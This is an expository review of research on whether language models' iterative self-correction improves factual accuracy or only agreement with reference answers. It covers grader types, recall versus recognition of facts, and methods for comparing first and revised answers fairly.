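# Does iterative self-correction by a language model improve factual accuracy, or only agreement with the reference?

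## How self-correction works and how its results are scored

In self-correction, a large language model answers a question, criticises its answer and then rewrites it. The model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, do not change during this process. Developers use self-correction to reduce hallucinations, plausible statements with no basis in fact, and several studies report higher factual scores after revision. Those scores usually come from comparing each answer with a stored one, called the reference, and an answer can move closer to the reference without becoming more accurate. Researchers also dispute whether self-correction works at all without outside help, and *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed.

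### One question through the loop

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues presented in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). One question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's football World Cup, and the reference answer is "Wout Weghorst". An invented run of the loop on this question might go as follows.

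The model first receives the question and some instructions about the form of the answer. It produces a draft: "Virgil van Dijk".

Next, the model receives the question, the draft and a request for criticism. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used the wording "Review the answer carefully and report any serious problems you find." The model then writes a short critique, perhaps that van Dijk is a defender who took a penalty in the shoot-out, and that a shoot-out penalty is not a goal in open play.

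For the rewrite, the model receives the question, the draft and the critique, and answers again with "Wout Weghorst". Some loops combine the critique and the rewrite in one call. When the steps are separate, one round takes three calls to the model and two rounds take five.

The loop also needs a rule for stopping. It can run for a fixed number of rounds, or until the critique finds no fault or the answer no longer changes. Some early experiments instead checked each answer against the answer key and stopped as soon as it was right. Under that rule a correct answer is never overwritten, so the score cannot fall. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 with and without this rule on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, with no documents to consult. Its score rose from 49% to 59% when the key stopped the loop. Without the key, the model had to choose whether to keep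 each answer and could also change correct ones. It scored 49% after one round and 43% after two. The sample is small and the model dates from 2023, but the task is close to the one at issue here, a model revising facts recalled from memory.

The common form of the self-correction loop comes from Self-Refine (Aman Madaan and colleagues, 2023), in which one model alternates between giving feedback on its text and refining it, with no further training. The method was inspired by how people revise their own work, such as rereading a curt e-mail and softening it, or tidying up hasty code. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists Self-Refine's main tasks as mathematics, coding and dialogue. Success on such tasks does not automatically carry over to factual questions, because the writer of a curt e-mail already knows enough to improve it, while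 someone who has forgotten a date lacks the information needed to correct it.

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, designed a method in which a model checks its own factual claims. In their example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the model drafts a list that includes Hillary Clinton. The model then writes a separate question for each entry, such as where Clinton was born. It answers that she was born in Chicago and leaves her out of the final list. In the stricter versions of the method, the model answers these questions without seeing the draft, because models tend to repeat mistakes in the text they are given.

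On 56 questions of this type, the share of listed names that appeared in the Wikidata database rose from 17% to 36% for Llama 65B, an open model. The lists also became much shorter. The average number of wrong names per answer fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Most of the improvement came from removing names, which is useful but different from recalling better ones.

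### Who does what, and with what information

Self-correction and its scoring involve three roles, which are best kept distinct from the models that fill them. The generator writes the draft and every rewrite. The critic looks for faults inside the loop, and its verdict shapes the next draft. The grader scores the answers from outside the loop, and can be a few lines of code, a model or a person. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, compare the process to medicine, where the model that produces the first output is the patient, the critic is the doctor and the model that rewrites it is the treatment.

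A single model can write, criticise and score answers. In Chain-of-Verification, the same model drafts, checks and rewrites. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash write some of the answers in their pilot study and also serve as a grader of those answers. The study had no self-correction loop, but adding one would have been easy, and one model would then have filled all three roles. Models tend to favour their own text, so this arrangement needs to be tested separately.

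Loops also differ in where the critic's information comes from. Huang and colleagues use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a loop in which the model relies only on its own capabilities. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) similarly defines it as revision without new external evidence. The football example is intrinsic because all the text the critique added to the prompt came from the same weights as the draft.

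Other loops give the model outside information. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) connected the critic to a search engine. The model writes a query, and a program fetches the top result and returns at most 400 characters of it, which the model uses in its critique. The loop runs for up to three rounds and stops early if the answer stays the same through two corrections in a row. With ChatGPT as the model, the exact-match score on AmbigNQ, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose from 51.8% to 62.0%. Without the search engine, when the model had to write its own evidence, the score reached only 55.2%. With an older model, text-davinci-003, the loop without search lowered the score slightly, from 44.2% to 42.0%.

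Besides search, Kamoi and colleagues list code interpreters, Wikipedia, human feedback, stronger models and answer keys as options. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a more recent design, in which the model turns each claim in the draft into a question, answers it from retrieved documents and computes a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, the system fetches more documents and tries again. The system still gives the user any claims it cannot verify, but flags them.

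A gain from a loop of this kind may be real, but it is weak evidence that the model could have found the error unaided. A critic without the relevant evidence can also make answers worse. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a system revised its answers on the advice of a model that saw the question but not the source material, and its score ended lower than it started.

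### Types of grader

The simplest grader is exact match, which gives a point when the answer matches the reference string, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. If the reference is "Wout Weghorst", it accepts "Wout Weghorst" but rejects "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game", although both are right. A looser variant, containment, accepts any answer that contains the reference.

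Word overlap gives partial credit. The usual measure, token F1, combines precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The long answer about Weghorst is correct, but only two of its ten words are in the reference, so its precision is 0.2, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.33. "Wout Brama", the name of a different Dutch footballer, is wrong but gets a higher F1 of 0.5 because it shares one word of two with the reference.

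Many evaluations now use a language model as the grader. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write this as v = LLM(q, r, c), where the model takes a question q, a reference r and a candidate answer c, and returns a verdict v. SimpleQA's grader marks an answer correct if it fully contains the reference and does not contradict it, incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, and "not attempted" if it neither gives the reference in full nor contradicts it. Wei and colleagues checked 300 of its grades by hand and disagreed with two. *Cortex* (2026) still uses a prompt of this type.

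Because SimpleQA can grade a response as "not attempted", a model's accuracy depends on whether those questions are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of all questions correctly and GPT-4o 38.2%, but of the questions each model attempted, they answered 44.5% and 38.0% correctly. A self-correction loop that changes wrong answers to "I don't know" will raise accuracy on attempted questions without raising the share of all questions answered correctly, though that may still be good for users.

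A model grader's weights also favour one answer over another. Lee and colleagues replaced references with wrong ones and instructed models to grade by whatever reference the prompt contained. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so the problem depends heavily on the grader.

Feng and colleagues compared several graders with human annotators who looked up the facts themselves. They used answers that five older systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave to general-knowledge questions.

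| Grader | Average credit given to false answers | Average credit withheld from true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1% | 82% |
| Token F1 | 7% | 67% |
| Containment | 6% | 28% |
| Model with reference, yes or no | 3% | 20% |

All four are much more likely to reject a true answer than to accept a false one.

Without a reference, model graders tend instead to give wrong answers too much credit. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found this in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, where adding the reference reversed as many as 85% of verdicts in some settings. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that scores for the same response also vary between runs and cluster near the top of the scale.

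Some errors cannot be detected from a reply alone, as an example from Kumar and colleagues shows. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its retrieved passages did not answer the question. A model grader given only this reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When given the passages, one of which stated a price range, the same grader flagged the error.

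### Agreement with the reference is not the same as truth

Reference agreement is the share of answers that the grader counts as matching the reference. Factual accuracy is the share that are true, whether or not they match the reference. Each answer is either true or false, and the grader either counts it as a match or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Matches the reference | Does not match the reference |
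|---|---|---|
| **True** | Capital of Australia? Reference: Canberra. Answer: Canberra. | Name a country that borders Switzerland. Reference: France. Answer: Austria. |
| **False** | How many known moons does Saturn have? Reference, written in 2020: 82. Answer today: 82. (Astronomers have since confirmed many more.) | Capital of Australia? Reference: Canberra. Answer: Sydney. |

Reference agreement adds up the left column and factual accuracy adds up the top row. The gap between them is therefore

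accuracy − agreement = (true but unmatched) − (false but matched)

In practice, neither cell on the right of this equation is empty. Even SimpleQA, which includes only questions with a single answer on which two people had independently agreed, has an estimated error rate of about 3%. One of its questions was about the year in which an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but there were two such years. Among the answers that Feng and colleagues studied, about 30% of those labeled incorrect against the dataset's references were true, and about 4% of those labeled correct were not.

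Agreement with the reference may rise after self-correction because the answers have become more accurate, as when the model changes "Virgil van Dijk" to "Wout Weghorst". Most readers of such a result will assume this is what happened.

The answers may instead have moved closer to the reference in wording. If a rewrite cuts the ten-word sentence about Weghorst down to his name, its F1 triples from 0.33 to 1, although the rewrite adds no information about the match. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) raises the related concern that format repairs can be mistaken for self-correction in small and mid-sized models. The effect on agreement could be large. Suppose 42 of 100 first answers match the reference, though 2 of those are false, and 18 of the other 58 are true, which is close to the proportions Feng and colleagues found. Agreement is then 42% and accuracy is 58%. If revision only rewords 12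 of those 18 true answers to match the reference, agreement rises to 54% and accuracy stays at 58%.

A score may also rise after self-correction because the grader's false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it passes as correct, is higher for the last answers than for the first. Sometimes the grader has changed, since companies can update hosted models without notice. More often, the grader is the same but the answers have changed in a way that makes it more likely to pass wrong ones. For example, if a model hedges on its second attempt and writes "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst", the answer will pass a containment check, though SimpleQA's rules count it as incorrect. Polished writing may also make a model grader more likely to pass wrong answers. Communications of the ACM's *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* describes experiments with six models in which rewrites were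 often easier to understand but no better in substance. Those experiments covered translation, text generation and mathematics, so it is still unclear how much polish affects the grading of recalled facts.

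## Whether a model can recognise facts that it failed to recall

A person who cannot remember an actor's name may still pick it out of a list. Intrinsic self-correction depends on language models having a similar ability. A model has the same weights when it reviews an answer as when it writes one, so its criticism can only help if it is better at recognising a right answer than at producing one. Researchers call this advantage the generation-verification gap, and they disagree about whether it exists for facts.

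### How to measure the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the gap in terms of accuracy. A model answers the same question many times, a verifier rates each answer, and the answers with better ratings get more weight. The gap is the expected accuracy after this reweighting minus the expected accuracy before it:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that answers, g is the verifier, and J is the expected score. The verifier's rating of an answer is û_g, and w turns that rating into a weight. In the simplest case, accepted answers get a weight of 1 and rejected answers get 0. In intrinsic self-correction, f and g are the same model.

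Suppose a model answers the World Cup question from the previous section ten times. It gives the right name four times and a wrong name six times, so its accuracy is 40%. When it checks these answers, it accepts three of the right ones and two of the wrong ones. Three of the five accepted answers are right, so accuracy is now 60% and the gap is 20 percentage points. If it had accepted half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, accuracy would have stayed at 40% and the gap would have been zero.

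More generally, let p be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Accuracy after filtering is then

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If a model gives both right and wrong answers, the share of right answers among those it accepts is higher than p, the share among all its answers, whenever it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones (a > b). The verdicts can therefore be quite unreliable and still help. If p is zero, no verdict can help, because there is no right answer to select. The gap between the two shares measures how much useful information the verdicts contain, but a self-correction loop may fail to use that information, because it writes a new answer instead of choosing among old ones.

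### Early results on factual questions

Song and colleagues measured the gap for 21 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, on 3,610 general-knowledge questions from Natural Questions. Each model gave 128 answers per question, then rated each answer by the probability it assigned to "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". The gaps ranged from −2.3 to +0.8 percentage points. With the same method, the Qwen-2 models showed clear gains on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

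| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy on facts | Gap on facts | Accuracy on mathematics | Gap on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 6.5% | −0.1 | 26.2% | +3.4 |
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 | 48.8% | +5.3 |
| 7B | 29.1% | +0.8 | 76.4% | +4.7 |
| 72B | 41.5% | +0.3 | 81.7% | +2.4 |

Their explanation was that a model can answer a trivia question only if its training included the fact, and that checking the answer requires the same fact. In mathematics, by contrast, a model can check an answer by working through the steps again.

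The factual test was narrow, though, because the models gave one-word verdicts without reasoning. Such verdicts were also erratic on mathematics, where Qwen-1.5 14B lost 5.6 points with them but gained 1.8 when it explained its verdicts first. A better way of asking might have revealed a gap on facts too.

The same study is a common source for the idea that self-improvement stops after a few rounds. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models generate answers to GSM8K problems, keep the ones they judged correct, train on them, and repeat the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The answers also became less varied, possibly because the models rejected right answers that they rarely gave. However, each round changed the models' weights and the problems were mathematical, so the result does not show how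 many times a model should rewrite a factual answer.

### How models learn, lose and update facts

Recall and recognition are hard to study with real facts because nobody knows exactly how often each fact appeared in a model's training data. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, therefore used 150 invented facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences per fact. The Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families each supplied two models, one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion.

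During training, the researchers repeatedly tested recall by asking what cures the disease. They tested recognition by proposing a cure, sometimes a false one, and asking whether it was correct. All eight models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. For a time, a model could judge proposed answers with accuracy well above chance while producing almost none of the correct answers. More training usually closed this gap, although the smaller Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end of training.

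The researchers then trained the same models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. Recall of the invented facts collapsed. Recognition declined more slowly and then levelled off, and it held up best in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts. A model can therefore recognise facts that it fails to recall, both when it has only partly learned them and when it has partly forgotten them.

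In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues changed every training sentence to say that a different substance cured the disease. The models then gave the new answer instead of the old one when asked for the cure, but confirmed both when asked to check a proposed cure. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. The new sentences never stated that the old answer was wrong, and real updates often leave this out too. For example, an article with the latest count of Saturn's moons may not mention that 82 is out of date. A critic in this state would accept both the current answer and an outdated one.

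### Recall and recognition in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Davidson and colleagues could not control the training of commercial models, so they used real facts that get different amounts of coverage on the web. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. Share prices get the most coverage and lottery numbers the least, and recent years generally get more than earlier ones.

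The results fell into three regimes. With very little coverage, the models could neither recall nor recognise a fact. With somewhat more, they often recognised facts they could not recall, and with plenty they could do both. The models reached the third regime earliest for share prices and never fully reached it for lottery numbers from any year.

NBA games from around 2013 are an example of the middle regime. GPT 5.4 recalled the scores of about half of these games. It accepted 80% of the correct scores that the researchers proposed and rejected 88% of the false ones. Given two conflicting scores for a game, one of them correct, it would accept only the correct one about 70% of the time, only the false one about 2% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

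The researchers also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. These figures are averages over the three sets of facts, first at low reasoning effort and then at medium.

| Model | Facts recalled | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% → 45% | 82% → 90% | 64% → 61% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% → 31% | 71% → 91% | 54% → 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% → 64% | 82% → 86% | 83% → 84% |
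| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% → 62% | 89% → 90% | 75% → 77% |

More reasoning had almost no effect on recall, but it made the GPT models more likely to accept any proposed answer, right or wrong. A critic that reasons for longer may therefore accept more wrong answers.

Davidson and colleagues did not test self-correction, and these figures probably overstate how well a model would judge its own drafts. The false answers were random alterations of the true ones, such as a basketball score that was off by up to ten points. In a self-correction loop, the wrong answer is the model's own guess, which presumably still seems plausible when the same model acts as critic. Another experiment, using the Billboard Hot 100 music chart, supports this concern. When asked whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week, the models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the rank a week earlier or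 later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

This difference may also help explain why Song and colleagues found no gap on facts, since their models had to judge their own wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues suggest another reason: the models had already learned the facts in Natural Questions well enough for the gap to close. That can only be part of the explanation, because even the best model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The average gap would also be near zero if a model knew some facts well and others not at all.

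### Which facts a second look could repair

Taken together, these experiments suggest that the chance of repairing an answer depends on how well the model learned the fact.

| State of the fact in the model | Likely first answer | What self-correction could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly present in the training data | A guess or a refusal | Replace one guess with another, or withdraw the answer |
| Recognised but not reliably recalled | Often wrong | Repair it, if the right answer comes up during revision |
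| Well learned | Usually right | Repair an occasional slip |
| Updated, with old and new versions both confirmed | Usually the new version | Little, because the critic accepts the old version too |
| Learned wrongly | Wrong | Little, because the critic is likely to accept the error |

The last row is an inference, since none of these experiments trained models on false claims about the real world. The second row offers the most room for improvement, but recognition is not enough there. A critic may correctly reject "Virgil van Dijk" as the scorer without giving the model a better name. The revision has to produce "Wout Weghorst" before the model can recognise it.

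Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning before answering allowed models to correctly answer simple factual questions that they could otherwise almost never get right. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model never stored ("empty shelves") from facts that it stored but cannot retrieve ("lost keys"), and concludes that reasoning mainly helps with the second kind. For example, recalling details of the band Oasis's early years in Manchester might help a model recall the Boardwalk, a music club in the city.

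These findings seem to conflict with the flat recall figures for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. This may be because Davidson and colleagues compared low with medium effort, while the largest benefit may come from reasoning at all. The type of fact may matter too, since few related facts could help a model retrieve a lottery number. The benefit can also be small. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, to think step by step raised recall by 1.1 percentage points on one set of general-knowledge questions and 1.3 on another.

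Reasoning can also reduce accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues found that when a model invents facts while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be false. A written critique carries a similar risk, because an invented detail in it may lead the model to change a correct answer.

### Asking about the same fact in a different way

Chain-of-Verification, described in the previous section, instead draws out the model's knowledge with more specific questions. A model may list Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York because she is a famous New York politician, but a question about her birthplace points directly to the relevant fact. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that Llama 65B answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly, although only 17% of the names in its original lists were right. This shows that a model can hold information that contradicts its first answer,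 but it does not measure a gap in Song's sense because the two percentages refer to different questions.

On 418 questions from MultiSpanQA, the method raised precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall, here the share of the reference answers that the model gave, from 0.38 to 0.46. These questions ask for several short facts at once, such as who invented the printing press and in what year, and the model had no documents to consult. Deleting wrong answers cannot raise recall, so the revised answers must have matched more of the reference. This is some of the better early evidence that a model can add correct facts by checking its own work, although the score measures agreement with a reference.

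Dhuliawala and colleagues also had the model write short biographies, and used a second model with access to retrieved text to check each statement. After revision, the share of supported statements rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of statements per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these figures shows that supported statements fell from roughly 9.3 to 8.8 per biography, and unsupported ones from about 7.3 to 3.5. The revised biographies were more reliable but contained slightly less correct information.

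The results depended on whether the model could see its draft while it answered the check questions, and on whether it then compared each answer with the draft in a separate step. In the biographies, 60.8% of statements were supported when the model could see the draft and 63.7% when it could not. Adding the separate comparison to the latter version raised the share to 71.4%.

The questions' wording also mattered. On lists drawn from Wikipedia categories, precision was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes-or-no questions. In a few examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggested, much as the GPT 5.4 models accepted many false answers. An open question avoids this problem because it does not propose an answer.

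These results come from a 2023 model, and the method cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* warns that the method may confirm wrong answers without external data, especially in specialised fields such as engineering.

### Errors in the model's own text

A model may also have the knowledge to correct an error and still fail to use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same error in two different places. In one version, the user's message contained the error, for example the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the error was in the model's own reply, and the model continued writing from there. If a model corrects the user's error but not the identical one in its own reply, it cannot be missing the knowledge. Tsui calls the difference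 a blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply / accuracy after the same error from the user)

Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%, meaning that accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error appeared to be the model's own than when it appeared to be the user's. On altered GSM8K solutions, for example, the models reached the right answer 88% of the time when the user made the error and 18% of the time when it was in their own reply.

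Adding the word "Wait" after the error raised that 18% to 80%. Tsui attributes the blind spot largely to training data, in which example answers rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. Training one model on 5,306 examples that included such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

Reasoning models have little or no blind spot. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which was trained on long reasoning texts with many corrections, solved 92% of the altered GSM8K problems when the error was in its own reply and 89% when it was in the user's message. The 64.5% figure therefore should not be applied to current reasoning models.

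Tsui's finding may not apply to factual self-correction, because most of the errors were mathematical and Tsui inserted them into the models' replies. Many self-correction loops also paste the draft into a new prompt, where the model may treat it like someone else's text.

A smaller test by Tsui addresses recalled facts more directly. It took factual errors that two models had made and presented each model's errors back to it as the user's. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5.3% of its 76 errors, and Llama-3.1-8B corrected 10.8% of its 130. Both are small, older models and the samples are small, but making the error look like someone else's helped with only a few facts. For the rest, the test doesn't show whether the model lacked the fact or failed to use it.

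### Finding an error and fixing it

Tyen and colleagues, whose work Tsui cites, found that models could not find mistakes in reasoning but could correct them when told where they were. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates noticing that an answer is wrong, locating the error and producing a correct answer. It found that GPT-3.5 noticed 82% of its errors and a Claude model only 10%, yet both corrected errors at more than 1.6 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. A model that rarely reports errors may therefore still fix them when it rewrites its answer.

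Those results concern worked solutions, where errors are often easy to fix once found. A model that multiplied two numbers incorrectly can multiply them again, but when it recalls a fact incorrectly, there may be nothing to recalculate. If it cannot recall the right answer, the most accurate revision is to withdraw the wrong one.

Further rounds do not necessarily make it easier for a model to judge its own answers. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested a system that looks for the faulty step in its reasoning, goes back to it and continues from there. The model judged its own answers correctly 70% to 87% of the time in each round, and revision fixed more answers than it broke. In later rounds, the model flagged more of the wrong answers but became worse at recognising right ones. This may be partly because answers the model accepts are not revised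 again, so the remaining questions are increasingly those that are hard for it to judge.

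## Comparing first and last answers fairly

If a model recognises some facts that it fails to recall, revision could make its answers more accurate. Subtracting the first answer's score from the last answer's score is not a reliable test of this, because the difference can be positive even when the model has not found any errors by itself. This can happen, for example, when the loop had access to the reference or the first prompt left out part of the task.

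### Keeping the reference out of the loop

As the first section described, GPT-4's score on HotpotQA rose when an answer key was used to stop the loop and fell when the model had to decide for itself. Huang and colleagues found a larger contrast on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-3.5 initially answered 75.8% of the questions correctly. Its score rose to 89.7% with the key, but without it the score fell to 38.1% after one round and was 41.8% after two.

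Random guessing could have produced most of the gain seen with the answer key. Each question has five options. Suppose a program leaves the right answers alone and, for the other 24.2%, makes up to two different random guesses from the four remaining options. It will find the right option for half of those questions, which brings the score to 87.9%. GPT-3.5's score of 89.7% is therefore almost no evidence that it could find its own errors.

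A self-correction loop can also use the reference answers in less obvious ways. Kamoi and colleagues point to Reflexion, whose HotpotQA version checks each answer against the correct one and gives the model the result as feedback. Counting a question as right if any round got it right has the same effect as using the answer key to decide when to stop, because later mistakes cannot lower the score.

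Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, had four models answer clinical questions and explain their reasoning. A grading model split each explanation into single claims and checked them against reference material. Whenever it flagged an error, the researchers gave the answering model the flagged claims, labelled by type of error, and asked for a new explanation. For exam questions from the MedExpQA dataset, the prompt also included the reference that each claim had failed against. The same grader then checked the new explanations in the same way.

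On MedExpQA, the share of GPT-5.4-mini's claims that contradicted the reference fell from 4.2% to 2.0%, a reduction of 53%. The prompt contained no added reference for patient records, and the model's claims that conflicted with those records fell by 22%. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, did not improve measurably on either measure.

The experiment by Jang and colleagues is a fair test of whether a model acts on its errors once it sees them. They note that finding errors is a separate and harder task. The 53% reduction would be misleading as a measure of intrinsic self-correction, because the grader had already found the errors and the prompt contained the text that the grader would use again. The models also rewrote only flagged explanations, so they could not introduce errors into the clean ones. Part of the reduction may even come from the grader, since only the flagged explanations were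 regraded and some of its false alarms could disappear the second time.

### Starting from the best first answer

Kamoi and colleagues argue that a study of self-correction should start from the best first answers the model can give with the information available during self-correction. They found that many studies gave the revised answers an advantage besides the chance to revise.

| Advantage of the revised answers | Fairer comparison |
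|---|---|
| The loop uses the answer key | Use the key only for the final scoring |
| The revision prompt describes the task better | Put the same instructions in the first prompt |
| The model can search only while revising | Let it search before the first answer too |
| Only the correcting model gets extra training | Train the model that writes first answers as well |
| Revision uses more calls to the model | Give another method the same amount of computing |

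The second problem affected one of Self-Refine's tasks, in which a model had to write a coherent text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not make clear that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback step looked for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues reran the experiment with GPT-3.5, the share of concepts in the text rose from 53.0% to 61.1% over seven calls. When they added the missing instruction to the first prompt, a single call covered 81.8% of the concepts, and the same revision procedure lowered this to 75.1%.

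The same mistake can happen with factual questions. If only the revision prompt tells the model to think step by step or to give a person's full name, the comparison measures the effect of that instruction along with any effect of revising.

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed work up to May 2024 and concluded that no major study had shown successful self-correction by prompting alone, under fair conditions and on general tasks. They made an exception for tasks whose answers split into parts that are easy to check, such as the lists of politicians in Chain-of-Verification. They also argue that researchers who report that self-correction fails should have tested it with a strong correction prompt.

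### Choosing the best round afterwards

Reporting the highest score from several rounds of self-correction tends to overstate a model's accuracy. Suppose the true accuracy is 60% in each of four rounds and the test has 100 questions. Each measured score then has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points. If the four scores varied independently, the highest would average about 65%, even though no round is better than another. In practice, many answers stay the same from one round to the next, so the bias is usually smaller.

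Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in loops that rewrite a model's instructions instead of its answers. In each round, a Qwen model proposed four new versions of its instructions. The loop scored them on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. When the set had 16 questions, the final version's score on it was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

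After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were better than the one they would replace. This low rate makes the winner's curse worse, because a harmful change passes only when measurement error makes it look helpful. If a change truly lowers accuracy by one standard error of the measurement but appears to raise it, the measured effect is too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average.

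The bias should be smaller when a researcher chooses among five rounds of answers than when a loop tries dozens of instructions, but the remedy is the same. The researcher can fix the number of rounds in advance, or choose it on one set of questions and report the score on another. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 unused questions, the average bias disappeared. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so a small separate test gives an unbiased but imprecise score.

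### Counting repaired and broken answers

A fair pair of scores still hides what happened to individual answers. Revision can repair a wrong answer, break a right one, or leave the answer as right or wrong as it was. The repair rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right, and the breakage rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. (Here "right" means that the grader counts the answer as right.)

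Let a be the initial accuracy, r the repair rate and b the breakage rate. Before revision, a share 1 − a of the answers is wrong, and revision repairs a fraction r of these. The share that is right loses a fraction b. The change in accuracy is therefore

change = (1 − a) × r − a × b

The effect of revision on accuracy depends partly on how accurate the first answers were. Suppose revision corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right answers wrong for two models. A model that starts at 80% accuracy gains 0.2 × 30 = 6 points and loses 0.8 × 10 = 8, so its accuracy falls by 2 points. A model that starts at 40% gains 18 points and loses 4, so its accuracy rises by 14 points.

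The two effects cancel out when a = r / (r + b), which is 75% in this example. If both rates stayed constant, every model's score would move towards 75% with further rounds. The weaker model would go from 40% to 54%, 62% and 67%, and the stronger one from 80% to 78% and 77%. The scores would level off while individual answers kept changing. In practice, the rates probably change between rounds.

A score can stay the same or nearly the same after revision for different reasons. In one of Zhang's tests on GSM8K, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers before and after revision, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The procedure kept the first answer unless the model explicitly changed it, which the model almost never did. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, but 27 wrong answers had become right and 31 right answers had become wrong, counting unreadable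 answers as wrong.

For factual questions, "I don't know" should be counted separately from right and wrong answers. The formula shows no change when a model withdraws a wrong answer, and it shows the same loss whether the model withdraws a right answer or replaces it with a false one. A table of transitions between right, wrong and withdrawn answers separates these cases.

### Pressure to change answers

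A request for criticism can imply that something is wrong. One prompt that Huang and colleagues took from earlier work told the model to review its answer and "find problems" with it. They suggest that such a prompt pushes the model towards another option, especially on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often seem relevant to the question.

They also tried more balanced prompts. Llama-2 solved 62.0% of GSM8K problems at first. After one round of self-correction, it scored 43.5% with a prompt that said the answer could be either correct or incorrect but asked for "any serious problems", and 58.0% with a prompt that only asked it to verify the answer. A second round with the verification prompt lowered the score to 41.5%.

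Zhang tested how the wording of the revision instruction affects accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage that the model can read. Eleven models revised the same first answers under five types of instruction, from strongly encouraging them to keep the answer to strongly encouraging them to change it. Average accuracy fell under all five, but it fell least with a neutral instruction to check the answer and keep it unless the passage clearly contradicted it. As the encouragement to change answers grew stronger, the models corrected more wrong answers, but the number of right answers they made wrong grew faster.

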